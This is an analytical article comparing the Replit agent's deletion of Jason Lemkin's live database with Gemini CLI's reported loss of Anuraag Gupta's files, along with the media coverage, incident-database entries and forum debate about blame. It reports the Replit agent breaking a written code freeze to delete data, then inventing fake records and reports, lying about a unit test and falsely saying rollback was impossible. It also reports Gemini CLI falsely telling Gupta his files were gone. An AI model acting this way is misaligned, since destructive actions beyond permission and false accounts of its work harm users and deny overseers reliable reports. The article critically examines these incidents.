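Ars Technica covered Gupta's report alongside another from days earlier. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent several days building a prototype with Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had run up more than $600 in charges on top of his subscription, but on 12 July he still called the prototype "pretty, pretty cool". Replit's agent then deleted his live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and data on nearly 1,200 companies.

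Pairing the two incidents made sense at the time, because both men were vibe coding, both agents printed lurid admissions of guilt, and the stories appeared within the same fortnight. Ars Technica also offered a common cause, confabulation, which means producing a fluent and plausible statement without evidence for it. It wrote that both models had "confabulated successful operations" and then built on them. But if Gupta's files were only misplaced, Gemini CLI's moves had succeeded and the agent made up the failure.

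The cases differ most clearly in what the users had forbidden. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to protect his live systems. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent admitting that it had broken the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" in `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. Gupta had forbidden nothing and had asked his agent to move the files. The agent went outside the project directory without being told to, but that is a much smaller fault than overriding a written ban. The refused command in LatestLY's account may well have come from Lemkin's story.

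The losses also differed, though less than they first seemed, since neither man seems to have lost his data for good. Replit's agent did delete a live database. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible, but he found that the rollback worked. Gupta's agent also told him that his data was permanently lost, but his files had apparently never been deleted.

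Publications repeated both claims. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost", and WinBuzzer reported that Gupta's files were gone. Ars Technica wrote that, "like Gemini CLI", Replit's system had said it couldn't restore the data. It added that this proved incorrect for Replit, but didn't ask whether the same might be true of Gemini CLI.

The agent's false statements look like the worst part of the Replit case. Lemkin complained that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues" with fake data and fake reports, and that it lied about a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code. He also said it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. These inventions made the agent's work look better than it was, whereas Gemini CLI's confession made its work look worse. Austgate's *Vibe coding, liability, and prototyping* (2025), a blog post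 responding to the Ars Technica article, misses this difference by describing both models as trying to cover up their errors before admitting them. Gupta's agent reported success too early, but no account of the log shows it hiding a problem it had found.

Some of the Replit agent's statements about itself deserve the same doubt as Gemini's confession. It rated the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100 and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. The deletion itself is better supported than anything in Gupta's case because Replit's chief executive acknowledged it. According to WinBuzzer, he said the event was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and the company promised better guardrails. None of the coverage includes a comparable statement from Google about Gupta's files.

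### The database entries

Gupta's case is incident 1178 in the AI Incident Database. The entry lists one report, WinBuzzer's article, while the entry for the Replit case, incident 1152, lists five. The editors recommend the Replit case as a similar incident. The title and description of Gupta's entry use "reportedly" and "allegedly" and attribute the claim of deletion to Gupta. But the entry lists both Gupta and "Users of Gemini CLI" as harmed parties, though nothing in WinBuzzer's article concerns a second user. Someone counting harms from the database could easily mistake a single disputed case for a wider problem.

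The AI Incident Database's entry still described the files as "permanently deleted" in copies from June 2026, as did its page for Gemini CLI in a copy from July 2026. The entry's machine-translated Japanese version repeats the claim that the moves overwrote every file but one.

The editors' note on the entry links to the GitHub issue where Gupta apparently posted his retraction, though that page may no longer exist. The site has buttons for adding a new report or a response to an incident, so a correction only needs someone to submit it.

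The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from the news. The monitor's entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks*, is marked as AI-generated and carries a warning that the information does not represent the organisation's official views. It combines Gupta's missing files with an unrelated security flaw that let Gemini CLI run unauthorised code and send out a user's data unnoticed. According to the summary, these problems prompted Google "to issue urgent patches". The patches presumably dealt with the security flaw, though the wording could suggest that Google had accepted and repaired the fault Gupta reported. No other account mentions such a repair.

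The merger also affects the classification. The monitor classifies an event as an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. It labels this one an incident, citing the "irreversible data loss", which it counts as harm to property. It adds that a similar case with another coding agent reinforces the significance of the harm, so a pairing like Ars Technica's has become part of the argument. Without the data loss, "hazard" would be the better label, since the summary describes the security flaw as having made a leak possible and names no victim.

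### Why the correction did not spread

No outlet or database is known to have corrected its account. The AI Incident Database's copy of the WinBuzzer article is unchanged, and neither database entry mentions the retraction. Slashdot copied the Ars Technica and Mashable articles within about a day of publication, so its two stories don't show whether either outlet later added a note.

Lemkin's correction was reported much more widely. He announced on X that the rollback had worked, in a thread that reporters were already following, before Ars Technica and WinBuzzer wrote their articles. Both articles included the correction, as did a later article on data loss that flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* quotes. Hackaday's early version left it out.

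Gupta reported the recovery in a comment under a bug report, up to a few weeks after the coverage. Suttontom posted it to the Hacker News thread, which by then had several hundred comments, and frontpage's copy of the thread shows no replies to him. Gupta had announced the loss in a headline, but there is no sign that he did the same for the recovery. This partly excuses the reporters, who had no reason to go back to the page, but it is less of an excuse for database maintainers, because people consult their entries for years.

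### Who was to blame

Commenters on Hacker News and Slashdot assumed the files were gone and argued about who or what was to blame. They divided roughly into those who blamed Gupta, those who blamed a tool released too early, and those who blamed the industry for promising too much.

Gupta's critics argued that everyone knows agents make mistakes, so whoever runs one has to make sure its mistakes do little damage. On Slashdot, the first commenter under the Ars Technica story compared him to a product manager who tries out a trenching machine and cuts through a gas line. Another wouldn't run a script "written by all of humanity combined" on essential data without testing it first. Greymalik, who hated to blame the victim, asked on Hacker News why Gupta hadn't used Git or the built-in sandbox.

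Lupire replied to greymalik, "Why is the default broken?", because the sandbox was off unless a user turned it on. On Slashdot, one reader asked what a trained operator was and whether he could get certified. Another changed the analogy to an excavator whose operator asks for the bucket to go down and sees it go up. This comparison is better, because Gupta's commands looked right at the point when he could have read them.

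Some users accept this kind of blame. In a different case, Fortune (2026) quotes Grigorev, who had been using Claude Code and hoped that people would "learn from mistakes I made". Fortune notes that Claude Code lets users decide how often it stops to ask permission, and that some coders choose fewer stops to save time. Nobody has shown that Gupta made a similar choice.

After the retraction, he can no longer be criticized for losing his work through having no backup, because he hadn't lost it. He can still be criticized for publishing an accusation before looking through his own disk. He accepted this, writing, "I should have searched my system more thoroughly." Suttontom went further and accused him of having "created a false story". That is unfair if it means he invented it, since he had published the log that later readers used against him.

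Those who blamed the tool's age thought such a failure was to be expected from software a few weeks old. Lerc compared it to keeping no backup a year or three after the hard disk was invented. The best evidence on this side came from melodyogonna, who had watched Gemini CLI repeatedly fail to fix a small code-checking error. He then gave the same error to Aider, another command-line agent, using the same Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and it fixed the problem at once. One trial proves little, but it suggests the problem was in the program around the model.

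Jraph doubted that the technology's age was the problem. When another commenter recalled how unreliable early computer memory had been, he replied that engineers could make memory robust, but that a language model is unreliable by nature because it generates probable words. Rafaelmn asked why, if coding agents worked nearly as well as people claimed, one of the best-funded companies in the world had produced such a buggy one.

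The retraction most strongly supports the view that the tool was immature. If a stray backslash sent the folder to the drive root, that part of the failure was an ordinary bug in how two programs interacted, which Google could have found by testing on Windows and could fix permanently. Furyofantares wouldn't have run an agent in a Windows shell, but as anotherpaul replied, it clearly ought to work there, given how many people use Windows. The retraction also undercuts Aeolun's claim that the episode was an indictment of the Windows `move` command, which on this account put the files exactly where it was told to. Jraph's objection still applies to the rest of the session, in which the agent never checked the destination and then reported a loss it hadn't confirmed.

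The third group answered the charge of carelessness by blaming companies for selling these tools to people without training. One Slashdot reader wrote that vibe-coding tools are "specifically marketed" to the kind of person others were mocking, and another wrote that executives want such people so that they can stop paying programmers. On Hacker News, timr accused defenders of making ever more elaborate excuses "instead of just admitting that they oversold the idea". Rafaelmn listed examples, including Mark Zuckerberg wanting AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026 and Salesforce's Marc Benioff crediting AI with a 30% rise in productivity.

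Lerc replied that most of these were predictions, and that companies had been fairly open about what the tools could and couldn't yet do. A prediction about Meta's code in 2026 is not a promise that Gemini CLI could tidy a folder in July 2025. The critics also had much less evidence against Google than against Replit. Replit billed itself as a safe tool that makes vibe coding "accessible to everyone", according to the article flyingpenguin quotes. The closest equivalent in the coverage of Gupta's case is a remark about professional developers wanting "the vibe experience of coding", which WinBuzzer uses to show Google embracing vibe coding.

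Gupta's case is weaker evidence against the industry now that the files reported destroyed have been found. It still counts as evidence, because an agent that its maker offered to the public misplaced a folder and misinformed its user about it. But many of the people who cited the case as proof that nobody should trust an AI's word had relied on the agent's own claim that the files were lost.
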